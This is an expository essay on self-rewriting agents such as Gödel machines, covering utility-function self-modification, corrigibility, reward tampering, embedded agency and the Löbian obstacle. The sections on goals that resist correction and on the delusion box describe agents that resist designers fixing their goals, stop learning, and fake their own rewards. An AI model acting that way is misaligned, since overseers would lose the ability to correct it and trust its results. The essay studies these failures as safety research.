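Consistency is enough to rule out proofs of some false target theorems. Suppose the hardware and the environment are deterministic, the machine's lifetime is finite, and the axioms correctly determine what happens in every cycle of both futures. The theory can then, in principle, calculate S and W exactly. If S is 198,000 and W is 415,000, it proves S < W, so if it is consistent it can't also prove S > W.

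This argument fails when no finite calculation can settle the matter. Let H be a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA) and halts if it finds one. If PA is consistent, H runs forever. Gödel showed that PA can't then prove its own consistency, so we can add the false axiom "H halts" to PA without creating a contradiction. Suppose a machine with an unlimited lifetime has this axiom and must choose between a certain reward of 1 and a reward of 10 that arrives when H halts. It can prove that waiting for H is the better choice, so it will wait forever. At any moment it can verify that H hasn't halted, but this never contradicts the axiom, which includes no deadline.

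A consistent theory can also contain false probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot's axioms give a 1% chance that a bridge is closed, but the real chance is 30%. The trip takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed, while another route always takes 20. The robot proves that the bridge route takes 10.5 minutes on average and rewrites its route planner to use it. The real average is 25 minutes. No series of closures strictly contradicts the axiom, because a 1% event can happen many times in a row. Schmidhuber mentions that a failed prediction need not cause a contradiction in probabilistic settings, which he considers an advantage. But this also means a consistent theory may keep producing bad rewrites.

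In such cases, step 4 of the proof requires the theory to be sound at least for target theorems, meaning that every target theorem it proves is true. The machine can't establish this by proving its own theory sound, because Löb's theorem rules out such a proof in any consistent theory of this kind.

### Can the machine change its goal?

The Global Optimality Theorem takes the utility function as given, but the machine can replace that function too, provided it proves the new one is better according to the old one. According to Schmidhuber, this rule keeps the machine from adopting a "bogus" function that assigns huge rewards for nothing.

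Suppose the delivery robot's present function gives it 1 for each parcel, and it expects to deliver 30,000 parcels in its lifetime. A new function would give it 1,000,000 for standing still. After the change, the robot would deliver nothing. Its present function assigns that future a value of 0, compared with 30,000 without the change, so the target theorem is false.

Some changes to the utility function can still meet the proof requirement. The robot might replace its function with a formula that leads to the same decisions but takes less time to compute. It might even adopt a different goal if a customer who could inspect its code offered to have 50,000 parcels delivered in return, because switching would then score higher under its present utility function. The proof requirement therefore preserves the old goal only when keeping that goal is the best way to achieve it.

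The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, since a goal is more likely to be reached if future versions of the system pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their model, an agent chooses an ordinary action at each time step and can also choose any policy or utility function to use from the next step on. Everitt and colleagues measure the agent's performance by its original utility function.

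Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which differ in how they calculate the value Q of an action:

```
hedonistic:  Q = E[ u(t+1) + γ V(π) ]
ignorant:    Q = E[ u(t)   + γ V(π) ]
realistic:   Q = E[ u(t)   + γ V(π(t+1)) ]
```

Here u(t) is the current utility function and u(t+1) is the one the action installs. V is the value of what happens afterwards, either under the policy π the agent is evaluating or under the policy π(t+1) the action installs. In the ignorant and realistic formulas, V also uses the current utility function. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later utility.

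The paper illustrates the difference with a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command would make its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Suppose the program plays one game per time step, gets 1 for a win, wins 80% of its games, and has γ = 0.9. If it used the command, it would stop trying to win from the second game on and win only 10% of its games from then on.

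| Agent | Judges future games by | Predicts future moves from | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of using the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its current policy | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | 8 | 1.7 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. A hedonistic agent's optimal choice is always to install a utility function that returns 1, because this achieves the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ). An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only install policies whose actions are also optimal by its original utility function.

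The proof for realistic agents uses induction. Suppose that an agent has acted optimally so far and considers a new policy that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing this policy would give its current action a lower expected value than keeping a good policy would. An optimal agent therefore doesn't install it. A policy that the agent does install may still act badly in situations that never arise.

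Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues also allow changes that leave the value the same. The original target theorem and the relaxed one differ in a similar way.

A Gödel machine's target theorem has the realistic form, since it uses the current utility function to evaluate what the rewritten software would do. But the proof by Everitt and colleagues also assumes that the agent always finds the best action, and that neither utility nor the environment's responses depend on self-modifications as such. The second assumption excludes the case of the customer who pays the robot to change its goal.

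### When small errors grow

Without perfect optimisation, the result can fail badly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that may choose any action whose value is within ε of the best. After t steps of possible self-modification, the loss of future value can be as large as

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

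With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, discounting lets the possible loss grow from 0.01 at the first step to the maximum of 10 at step 67. A total loss of 10 that begins 66 steps from now has a present value of only 0.0096, which is within the permitted error. The agent may therefore install a program that will eventually incur the maximum loss. An agent that can't modify itself would face the same choice again later, when the loss was near, and would have to avoid it.

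An error in the agent's knowledge doesn't grow like this. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by at most ε, it loses at most about 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, no matter how long it runs. All of these losses are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly.

A Gödel machine has some protection because a target theorem allows no margin of error and Schmidhuber's usual utility function doesn't discount later rewards. Its false axioms are more like errors of knowledge. A designer who accepted approximately useful rewrites and discounted the future would lose this protection.

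### A goal that resists correction

Preserving the original goal is desirable only if that goal was right. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If the agent is supposed to learn its utility function from experience, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, because future changes to the function look harmful by its current one. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, if exploring lowers its expected utility.

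*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes changing the goal before the agent starts. The construction turns each goal that places no value on its own survival into a version under which the agent accepts updates. The agent otherwise acts as it would have under the original goal if, roughly speaking, the environment responds to both versions in the same way, apart from the chance that the goal survives.

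Permission to correct an agent is of little use if the agent can no longer learn from correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that rewrites which improve performance can also destroy the conditions for later learning. For example, an agent might enlarge the set of hypotheses it considers until it can no longer generalise to new cases from a limited number of corrections. Under a target theorem, this loss would weigh against a rewrite only if it reduced the machine's own expected utility.

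### Tampering with rewards, and mortality

An agent can also keep its utility function and change what goes into it. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess program altering the board software so that it reports wins. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own inputs. If the agent's goal is reward and reward is one of its inputs, it can set the reward to 1 forever. If the agent's average reward without the box is r, it will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For r = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

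Ring and Orseau remark that the Gödel machine's design wouldn't prevent it from tampering with its rewards. The machine can't overwrite its input storage directly, but its actions can change the outside device that sends the rewards. That would be a success according to the formula for u.

In a 2011 companion paper on self-modification and mortality, Orseau and Ring let an agent change its own code and give the environment read-only access to it. The agent can "die" by turning itself into a program that no longer optimises its utility function. Their test case is the Simpleton Gambit, in which an agent gets an extremely high reward if it changes itself so that it can take no action except a default one. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that a utility maximiser would accept because no other option gives as much reward. If the agent is wrong about the offer, it gets very little and can't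 recover. A Gödel machine would first need to prove that accepting is worthwhile, but a false axiom could let it do so.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can write to the agent's code as well. Ring and Orseau compare a reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, which gets 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They consider a special case in which the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. The reward-seeking agent can use the delusion box to get the full reward as long as its code is intact. The two agents then have effectively the same utility function, so their optimal behaviour is the same. Ring and Orseau think this holds more widely, though their argument covers only the special case.

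### Is it still the same agent?

By the survival agent's standard, an agent stops existing when a single bit of its code changes, so a Gödel machine that sped up its sorting routine would count as dead. This is too strict for a system meant to rewrite itself. Running on the same physical machine isn't a reliable standard either. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that a self-improving system may eventually adopt a very different architecture, perhaps spread over many computers.

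In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) describe an agent as a part of its environment that the environment computes. They ask whether the agent's identity lies in its initial program, its utility function or something else, and leave the question open. In one of their examples, the agent is a pattern of cells in a grid that changes by simple rules, and its utility is 1 while a smaller pattern, its "heart", survives. The agent and its heart may drift away from the cells where they started. The utility function determines which initial program is best, but it doesn't have to appear in that program.

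Orseau and Ring also observe that a Gödel machine, as Schmidhuber defines it, can't predict that people will update its code or memory from outside. Its hardware axioms describe only changes that the machine's own computation makes. An outside edit could therefore make those axioms false and invalidate the proofs the machine relies on.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that we can say what changed in a system only if some part of it stayed fixed. Perrier represents an update as an operator U and a test of identity as an operator Π. The test is stable if updating and then testing gives the same result as testing and then updating (UΠ = ΠU). If updates also alter how the system tells its states apart, most candidate tests fail this condition. Identity then depends on which features an observer decides to hold fixed.

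Perrier classes the Gödel machine as a system with a fixed background, which is its standard for proving that a change is beneficial. This is right for any single rewrite, since the current axioms and target theorem decide whether it goes ahead. But the standard can change over a series of rewrites, because Schmidhuber allows the machine to replace both the axioms and the target theorem.

The machine can make decisions without settling the question of identity, because its utility function adds up rewards until the end of its life, regardless of which software earns them. If version A replaces itself with version B, and B later replaces itself with version C, A's proof must already have covered C's possible effects on A's utility. This matters most if B has a different utility function, because B will then use that function to evaluate C.

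## What can a self-rewriting agent do that a fixed-code agent cannot?

An agent that can rewrite all of its code is harder to analyse than one that can't, so it needs an advantage to justify that difficulty. Schmidhuber compares the Gödel machine with four fixed-code designs: Levin's universal search and three by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. All four have strong mathematical guarantees, but each has a central procedure that it can never change.

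### Universal search and HSEARCH

BIOPS, the Gödel machine's first proof searcher, is a version of universal search. Levin designed the original for inversion problems, in which we know a function g and a value x and want some y with g(y) = x. In factoring, for example, g multiplies two numbers, x is their product, and y is the pair we want to find. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that Levin's method runs all programs in parallel and checks every output.

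As with BIOPS, the method is slowed by a constant factor that depends on the length of the successful program. For a 40-bit program, the factor is about a trillion. Because the rule for allocating time is hardwired, the method may be slowed by the same factor on the next problem, even if the same program solves it.

Universal search also needs a quick way to check answers, and an agent that collects rewards over its whole life doesn't have one. Schmidhuber points out that the obvious way to test a lifelong behaviour takes the agent's whole life, which leaves no time to test another.

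Hutter's HSEARCH replaces the checking of answers with proofs about programs. It starts from a specification of the function to compute, such as a slow program, and runs three routines side by side:

- One routine gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs in order of length and looks for programs that provably compute the same function within a provable time bound.
- Another 10% goes to calculating those time bounds for the current input.
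- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest time bound found so far.

Hutter proves that for any provably correct program p with a provable time bound t_p(x), the total time on input x is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time(t_p, x) + c_p

Here time(t_p, x) is the time needed to compute the bound, and the constants d_p and c_p don't depend on x. Schmidhuber describes the leading factor as barely above 1, but Hutter's proof gives 5, or just above 4 at best.

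Suppose we give HSEARCH the standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes about 2n³ operations. Another method takes about n^2.81 operations, apart from a constant factor. For large enough matrices, HSEARCH would take at most about five times as long as this other method, even though we gave it only the standard one.

The difficulty is c_p, which covers the search for the proof. For a proof of l bits, Hutter's estimate is 40 · 2^(l+1) times a term of order l². For a 1,000-bit proof, that is roughly 10^309 steps, even ignoring the unknown constant in the l² term. HSEARCH may also prove more than is needed, because it accepts only programs that are correct for every input, so someone who wants to factor a single number has to wait for a proof about all numbers.

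### AIXI and its time-bounded version

AIXI is Hutter's model of an ideal agent that learns from rewards. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to environments with short descriptions, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward up to some horizon. Schmidhuber reports Hutter's result that the average reward of such an agent approaches the best possible in every environment it considers, if some single policy can achieve this in all of them.

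The whole formula is fixed, and no computer can evaluate it. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2001) explains that a program can produce a series of trial actions that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody can be sure when it has settled.

AIXI(t,l) is a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle, and it uses proofs of length L to select them:

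1. Before it acts at all, it generates every string of L bits. It keeps each string that proves that some program never overestimates its own future reward.
2. It discards the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each program proposes an action and predicts the reward it will earn.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest prediction.

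AIXI(t,l) needs the proofs because otherwise a program that always predicted a million would win every time. Its prediction is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates.

Schmidhuber puts the set-up time on the order of L · 2^L and the time per cycle on the order of t · 2^l. The table shows both times for a computer that performs a billion steps per second, with t = 1,000 and all hidden constants set to 1.

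| L and l, in bits | Set-up steps, L · 2^L | Set-up time | Steps per cycle, t · 2^l | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,240 | 0.00001 seconds | 1,024,000 | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁷ | 0.02 seconds | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 30 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 32 seconds | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 years | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 36 years |

Fifty bits is about six typed characters, far too short for a useful proof or program. Hutter's own paper gives a set-up time of order L² · 2^L, which raises the 1.8 years in the last row to 89 years.

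### Why a constant slowdown matters to an agent

Computer scientists often describe running times in O() notation, which ignores constant factors. A program takes O(n) steps if, for some constant C, it takes at most C · n steps whenever n is large enough. A program that takes 3n steps and one that takes 10^1000 · n steps are both O(n). The notation is useful for comparing how running times grow, but it can hide enormous running times. Hutter warns about this and calls his paper "another O() warning".

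An agent with a limited life can't ignore such a constant, because every wasted step may cost it reward.

Suppose a fixed search method is a million times slower than the best program on each of 1,000 tasks, and the best program needs one second per task. The fixed method finishes after about 32 years. A self-rewriting machine might spend its first year finding a rewrite and proving that it cuts the slowdown to a factor of a thousand. The 1,000 tasks would then take another 12 days. With only ten tasks, the fixed method would finish in 116 days, before the rewrite was ready.

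The machine must find its first useful rewrite with its original searcher, at the original slowdown. It may also find no proof. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. Schmidhuber concedes that, on an extreme reading, this might mean that only trivial improvements can be proved. He replies that the theorem concerns functions on infinitely many inputs, while a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events.

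In his example of the rewarding lever, AIXI(t,l) is the solver with the long, unrewarded set-up phase. With L = 50 and one press per second, it would miss 56 million rewards while waiting for the set-up to finish. A Gödel machine can avoid this loss with a short proof, but AIXI(t,l) on its own would have to finish the set-up first.

### A fixed program can run any other program

A programmer could get the behaviour of a self-rewriting agent from fixed code by using an interpreter, a program that reads another program as data and carries out its instructions. The interpreter never changes, but the program it runs can rewrite itself completely. A fixed interpreter can therefore compute anything a Gödel machine can.

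The interpreter doesn't have to be much slower either. In *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, Cook and Reckhow (1973) compared a machine whose program is fixed with one that stores its program in memory and can change it. They proved that if either machine can solve a yes-or-no problem within a given time, the other can do so within a constant multiple of that time.

The fixed-code machine can simulate the self-modifying one by storing that machine's memory in an array and interpreting the instructions there. The self-modifying machine can simulate the fixed-code one by replacing each instruction with at most six of its own. For instance, the fixed-code machine can store a number at an address it has just calculated. The self-modifying machine has no instruction for this, so it writes the calculated address into its next instruction and then executes that instruction.

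*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) extends the argument to agents that revise themselves repeatedly and can consult an outside source of answers A, such as a database. Let C(A) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some program with access to A can decide. Without outside help, C(A) contains only the problems that ordinary programs can decide.

The agent's state s includes everything that can change: its solver, memory, training method, evaluator and the procedure that improves them. A rule T, which may consult A, produces each state from the previous one:

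s(t+1) = T(s(t))

Lu proves that if this process always stops with the right answer to a problem D, then D is in C(A). In the proof, a single fixed program with access to A simulates T one step at a time, whether a step rewrites a data file or the improvement procedure. So no amount of self-revision lets an agent decide, for every program that uses A, whether that program halts. The theorem also covers Gödel machines, as long as A includes all the information they receive from their environment.

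The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent is deterministic, and its answers have to be exactly right on every input.
- A includes every outside answer the agent uses. A new source of information can enlarge the set of problems the agent can decide, even if its code stays the same.
- One computable rule carries out all the revisions. For any single yes-or-no question, either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct program, but there may be no computable way to choose between them for every question.
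- There is no limit on time or memory.

The last assumption matters most here, because a program that answers after 10^300 steps and one that answers after ten count equally in C(A). Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps adding answers to a table. It can answer more and more questions quickly, although C(A) stays the same. Lu therefore says that the theorem sets no upper limit on practical improvement.

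### What difference remains

The practical difference depends on what the fixed code controls. Hutter describes a simple form of universal search that runs program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every fourth step, and program k once every 2^k steps. One of these programs is a Gödel machine, and if it is number 50, it gets one step in about 10^15. It can rewrite all of its own code but can't change the schedule that runs it. A plain interpreter would give the same Gödel machine all of the computing time except for a modest overhead.

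An interpreter that only carries out instructions is much like the processor, which is also fixed in Schmidhuber's model. HSEARCH's fixed code also decides how to use time, and it keeps giving 10% of its time to proofs even if the fastest possible program is already running. A Gödel machine can delete its proof searcher when it can prove that doing so is worthwhile, which frees time and memory.

The code that decides which changes to accept can also be fixed. If that code tests each of a robot's rewrites on last month's trips, the robot will keep using the same test after the city changes its road layout. It might be able to work out that the test is out of date, but it couldn't replace it. A Gödel machine can review and replace its acceptance test in the same way as the rest of its code.

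A system with fixed outer code can still change much of how it learns. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, for example, lets the programs it tests change the probabilities of the instructions that follow them, which can speed up later searches considerably. But the solver can't change how it divides time between old and new programs, so it can't avoid the slowdown this division causes.

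### Agents that are part of their world

All the designs so far separate the agent from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but whose brain can't be affected by anything in the game. AIXI also could not fit inside any environment it considers, because those environments are all computable and AIXI is not. A real agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same kind of parts, and has no sharp boundary where its inputs and outputs begin.

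The separation can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 per day for 30 days, and each night there is a 10% chance that a power cut will permanently erase its software. Installing a backup takes the whole first day and protects the software from then on. If the robot assumes that nothing outside can alter its software, it expects 300 without the backup and 290 with it, so it skips the backup, even though its true expected total without it is only about 96.

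Orseau and Ring remove the separation in two stages. In the first, the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program it actually gets. A separate and unlimited computer still runs the agent. In the second, the environment does the agent's computing as well. They define the value of a history of agent states π₁, π₂, … as follows:

V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) · [ γ_t · u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t) ]

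The sum is over all possible next states π_t, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces each one. The utility function u scores the history so far, and γ_t is the weight given to step t. The formula has no separate term for the agent's action because the environment computes whatever the agent does. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest expected value among programs up to some maximum length.

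AIXI(t,l) requires a time limit t, but this definition doesn't, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. The agent may also grow beyond its initial maximum length after the first step. However, Orseau and Ring note that for every embedded agent there is an environment that recognises the agent's code and never rewards that agent, while rewarding every other agent at every step. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run.

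According to Orseau and Ring, an embedded agent could improve the device that runs it, whereas a Gödel machine as currently defined cannot predict or control such effects. Schmidhuber's example of a machine that spends ten years building faster hardware seems to conflict with this, unless the new hardware is a separate computer in the machine's environment. The machine could use that computer, but its axioms treat the processor it started on as unchangeable.

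MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, by Demski and Garrabrant, objects that this definition relies on an extremely intelligent designer who looks at the world from outside and picks the best agent to put into it, which an agent inside the world can't do. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that their framework avoids the problem of self-reference by comparing the values of finished agents. The framework therefore defines the best embedded agent without explaining how such an agent should reason about itself.

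### Keeping one level fixed on purpose

A designer might accept some permanent slowdown and keep part of the code fixed so that it is easier to analyse. Proving that a system will always have some property is simpler if the code responsible for that property never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, for example, rewrites its agent code but leaves the underlying language model frozen.

Lu gives a small example in which a fixed guard works perfectly. A learner has to discover a rule that adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and returns 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. A teacher gives the correct result for any number the learner asks about. The learner may rewrite the program that chooses its questions, but the guard blocks every question whose answer already follows from earlier ones.

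Suppose the learner asks about 3 and 5, which are 011 and 101 in binary, and then wants to ask about 6, or 110. The guard blocks the question because the learner can get the answer for 6 by adding the answers for 3 and 5 without carrying. The learner asks about 1 instead, and after three answers it knows the whole rule. Lu proves that no method can guarantee success with fewer questions, so rewriting the guard couldn't reduce the number needed in this case.

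In an experiment with 12 digits, Lu compared ways of choosing the questions under such a guard. All needed 12 questions, but they differed in how soon the learner could answer the most common kinds of input. Halfway through, Lu changed which inputs were common. After the change, a frozen question program could answer an average of 9% of inputs before the last question, while one that kept revising itself could answer 50%. A fixed rule that chose each question based on the current inputs reached 53% with far less computation than the self-revising program, so beating the frozen program didn't require self-modification.

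The guard works because the designer knows in advance that the rule depends on three digits in a simple way. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract this kind of knowledge from arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidate programs. In an open-ended environment, the designer would have to guess what the guard should check. If the guess is wrong, the agent can't correct it, so people have to notice the mistake and change the guard.

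A fixed outer level also doesn't prevent the levels below it from modifying themselves. *Embedded Agency* warns that a search through a rich enough set of programs may find one that is an agent with its own goal. That program could rewrite itself while the outer level stayed the same. A proof about the outer level would protect the system only if it covered everything such a program might do. A Gödel machine faces the same difficulty when it reasons about its successor.

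## Why can an agent not prove that its own proofs are trustworthy?

If an agent builds a successor that acts only on proofs, it has to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet, so it needs a general reason to believe them. Löb's theorem rules out the obvious reason, a proof in the agent's own theory that the theory is sound, if the theory is consistent and at least as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA).

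### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory at least as strong as PA, and let □φ mean that T proves φ. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb's theorem answered a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that it is true but unprovable. Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability is provable. Martin Löb showed that it is. PA proves □H → H because H and □H are equivalent in PA, so by Löb's theorem it also proves H.

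The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the bridge is open." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its "if" part holds, so the bridge is open. We have shown that if the sentence is true, the bridge is open. That is the sentence itself, so it is true, and the bridge really is open. The same argument would prove anything, so something must be wrong with using "true" this way.

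Löb's proof uses "provable" instead. It needs a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then φ". Such a sentence exists for every φ, by much the same trick that lets a program contain its own text. If L is provable, it follows only that φ is provable. To conclude that φ is true, we need the assumption □φ → φ.

The proof uses three properties of provability:

- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and T can reproduce any such calculation.
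- Distribution: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A, we can join them and add one step to get a proof of B.
- Introspection: T proves □A → □□A. This is necessitation again, but as a theorem of T.

Necessitation applies only to theorems. It doesn't mean that T proves A → □A, which would make every true statement provable.

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Each line in the table is a theorem of T.

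| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | This is part of what L means. |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Line 1 is a theorem, so necessitation applies. |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | By distribution, a proof of L would give a proof of "if L is provable, then φ". |
| 4 | □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ) | By distribution, if "if L is provable, then φ" and "L is provable" both have proofs, so does φ. |
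| 5 | □L → □□L | By introspection, if L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable. |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 3, 4 and 5 together show that if L has a proof, so does φ. |
| 7 | □φ → φ | This is the assumption. |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 together lead from a proof of L to φ itself. |
| 9 | L | Line 8 is exactly what L means. |
| 10 | □L | Line 9 is a theorem, so necessitation applies. |
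| 11 | φ | This follows from lines 8 and 10. |

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ, true or false. The proof first uses the assumption at line 7, and T proves φ at line 11.

So T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only for statements φ that it already proves, and for those the implication is useless. T can't prove the implication for any other statement, even when the implication is true.

### Why a theory can't prove its own consistency

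Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction ⊥, such as 0 = 1. Since ⊥ is false, □⊥ → ⊥ holds only if T does not prove ⊥, which means that T is consistent. If T proves its own consistency, then it proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥. A consistent theory of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency. In this case, L means "if L is provable, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to "L is not provable", the sentence Gödel used in 1931.

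PA cannot prove that its own proofs are trustworthy even in very simple cases. For example, PA proves that 2 + 1 ≠ 4, so to prove "if PA proves 2 + 1 = 4, then 2 + 1 = 4", it would have to prove that it never proves 2 + 1 = 4. This would amount to proving its own consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement.

None of this is a reason to doubt PA. Mathematicians prove that PA is consistent by using stronger theories, such as set theory. A proof within PA wouldn't be good evidence anyway, because an inconsistent PA would also prove that PA is consistent.

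### A parent and its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this limit to self-modifying agents in a 2013 draft paper. They wanted agents that "tile", meaning that each agent approves a successor with the same goal and nearly the same design, and that successor can approve another.

In their model, a parent A1 can build a successor A0. Both pursue a goal G. Call an action safe if it either achieves G or leaves things undisturbed. A1 may build A0 only if it proves in its own theory, T1, that doing so is safe. A0 follows the same rule and takes an action only if it has proved in its theory, T0, that the action is safe. Write □₀ for provability in T0. A1 might reason as follows:

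1. A0's code blocks every action that comes without a proof of safety. So for every action a, if A0 takes a, then □₀(a is safe).
2. For every action a, if □₀(a is safe), then a is safe.
3. So for every action a, if A0 takes a, then a is safe.
4. If A0 takes no action, it disturbs nothing. So building A0 is safe.

A1 can prove step 1 by reading A0's code, and steps 3 and 4 follow from the earlier ones. The difficulty is step 2, which is the soundness schema for T0, applied to statements about safety. If T0 and T1 are the same theory, Löb's theorem lets A1 prove step 2 for an action only if A1 can already prove that the action is safe. A1 would therefore have to prove that every action A0 could take is safe, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

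Suppose A1 is the delivery robot and wants to install a faster version of itself. A1 can prove that driving into the river is unsafe, and it would also like to prove that the new version will never do it. The new version drives into the river only if it finds a proof in T1 that doing so is safe. If T1 is consistent, it can't contain that proof, but A1 can't prove that T1 is consistent. A1 therefore can't rule out that the new version will find such a proof.

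Giving A0 a stronger theory doesn't help. If T0 proves everything that T1 proves, then the soundness of T0 implies the soundness of T1, so in proving T0 sound, A1 would again be proving the soundness of its own theory.

When A1 proves that an action is safe, it acts on the theorem itself, so this obstacle doesn't arise in its own decisions. It needs the soundness schema only when it knows that a proof exists, or would have to exist, but doesn't have the proof.

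A1 could also avoid the obstacle by working out exactly what A0 will do and proving that each action is safe. But A1 would then have to do all of A0's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt the principle that a parent should be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions. They call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. A1 can still forbid some actions, for example by building a robot that is physically unable to leave the road. The obstacle concerns the choices that A1 leaves to A0's judgement.

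Fallenstein and Soares describe a similar agent and compare its reasoning with that of its designers. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a program called the suggester, which nobody fully trusts. The suggester may propose another action, along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the action only if the proof is valid.

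The designers justify this arrangement by noting that the agent takes either the fallback or an action that its theory proves to be at least as good. They believe the theory's theorems, so they conclude that the agent will do at least as well as the fallback. The agent can't use this argument to approve a successor with the same theory, because it can't prove that the theorems are true. If the designers added the missing step as an axiom, Löb's theorem would let the agent prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available.

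### Knowing that a proof exists

The same difficulty arises without any self-modification. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine M that is allowed to act once it has proved a sentence A. To save time, M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in M's own theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M knows that the assistant reasons correctly in the theory, but from this it can conclude only that A is provable. To act, M has to obtain the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

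In a variant, M itself finds a short proof that it could prove A in principle, but it can't act on that proof, and the shortest proof of A itself is astronomically long.

M's designers could solve both problems by letting M also act when it has proved □A, but Weaver shows that this isn't enough. M might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half. A person who trusts the theory would conclude that A is true in both cases, but the new rule still doesn't let M act. Adding □□A, □□□A and so on to the list of acceptable theorems doesn't help either.

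### Successors with weaker theories

A theory can't prove its own soundness, but a stronger theory can prove it. PA+1 is PA with the following axiom for every statement φ(n) about a number n:

for all n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n)

This is the soundness schema for PA, extended to statements about every number at once. PA+2 adds the same kind of axiom about PA+1, and PA+3 adds one about PA+2. If PA is sound, so are all the others.

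Suppose A1 reasons in PA+3 and its proposed successor reasons in PA+2. A1 can now prove step 2 of its argument, because PA+3 includes the soundness of PA+2 as an axiom. The same reasoning covers any agent the successor builds, because building an agent is an action that the successor must first prove safe. The successor can then approve an agent that reasons in PA+1, and that agent can approve one that reasons in PA.

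| Theory the agent uses | Strongest successor it can approve | Longest possible chain of successors |
|---|---|---|
| PA+3 | PA+2 | 3 |
| PA+2 | PA+1 | 2 |
| PA+1 | PA | 1 |
| PA | None in this series | 0 |

An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) can't approve a successor that also reasons in PA, so the chain of rewrites ends there unless the agent accepts a successor with an even weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares build the same kind of chain on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent that starts seven levels above ZFC can rewrite itself seven times.

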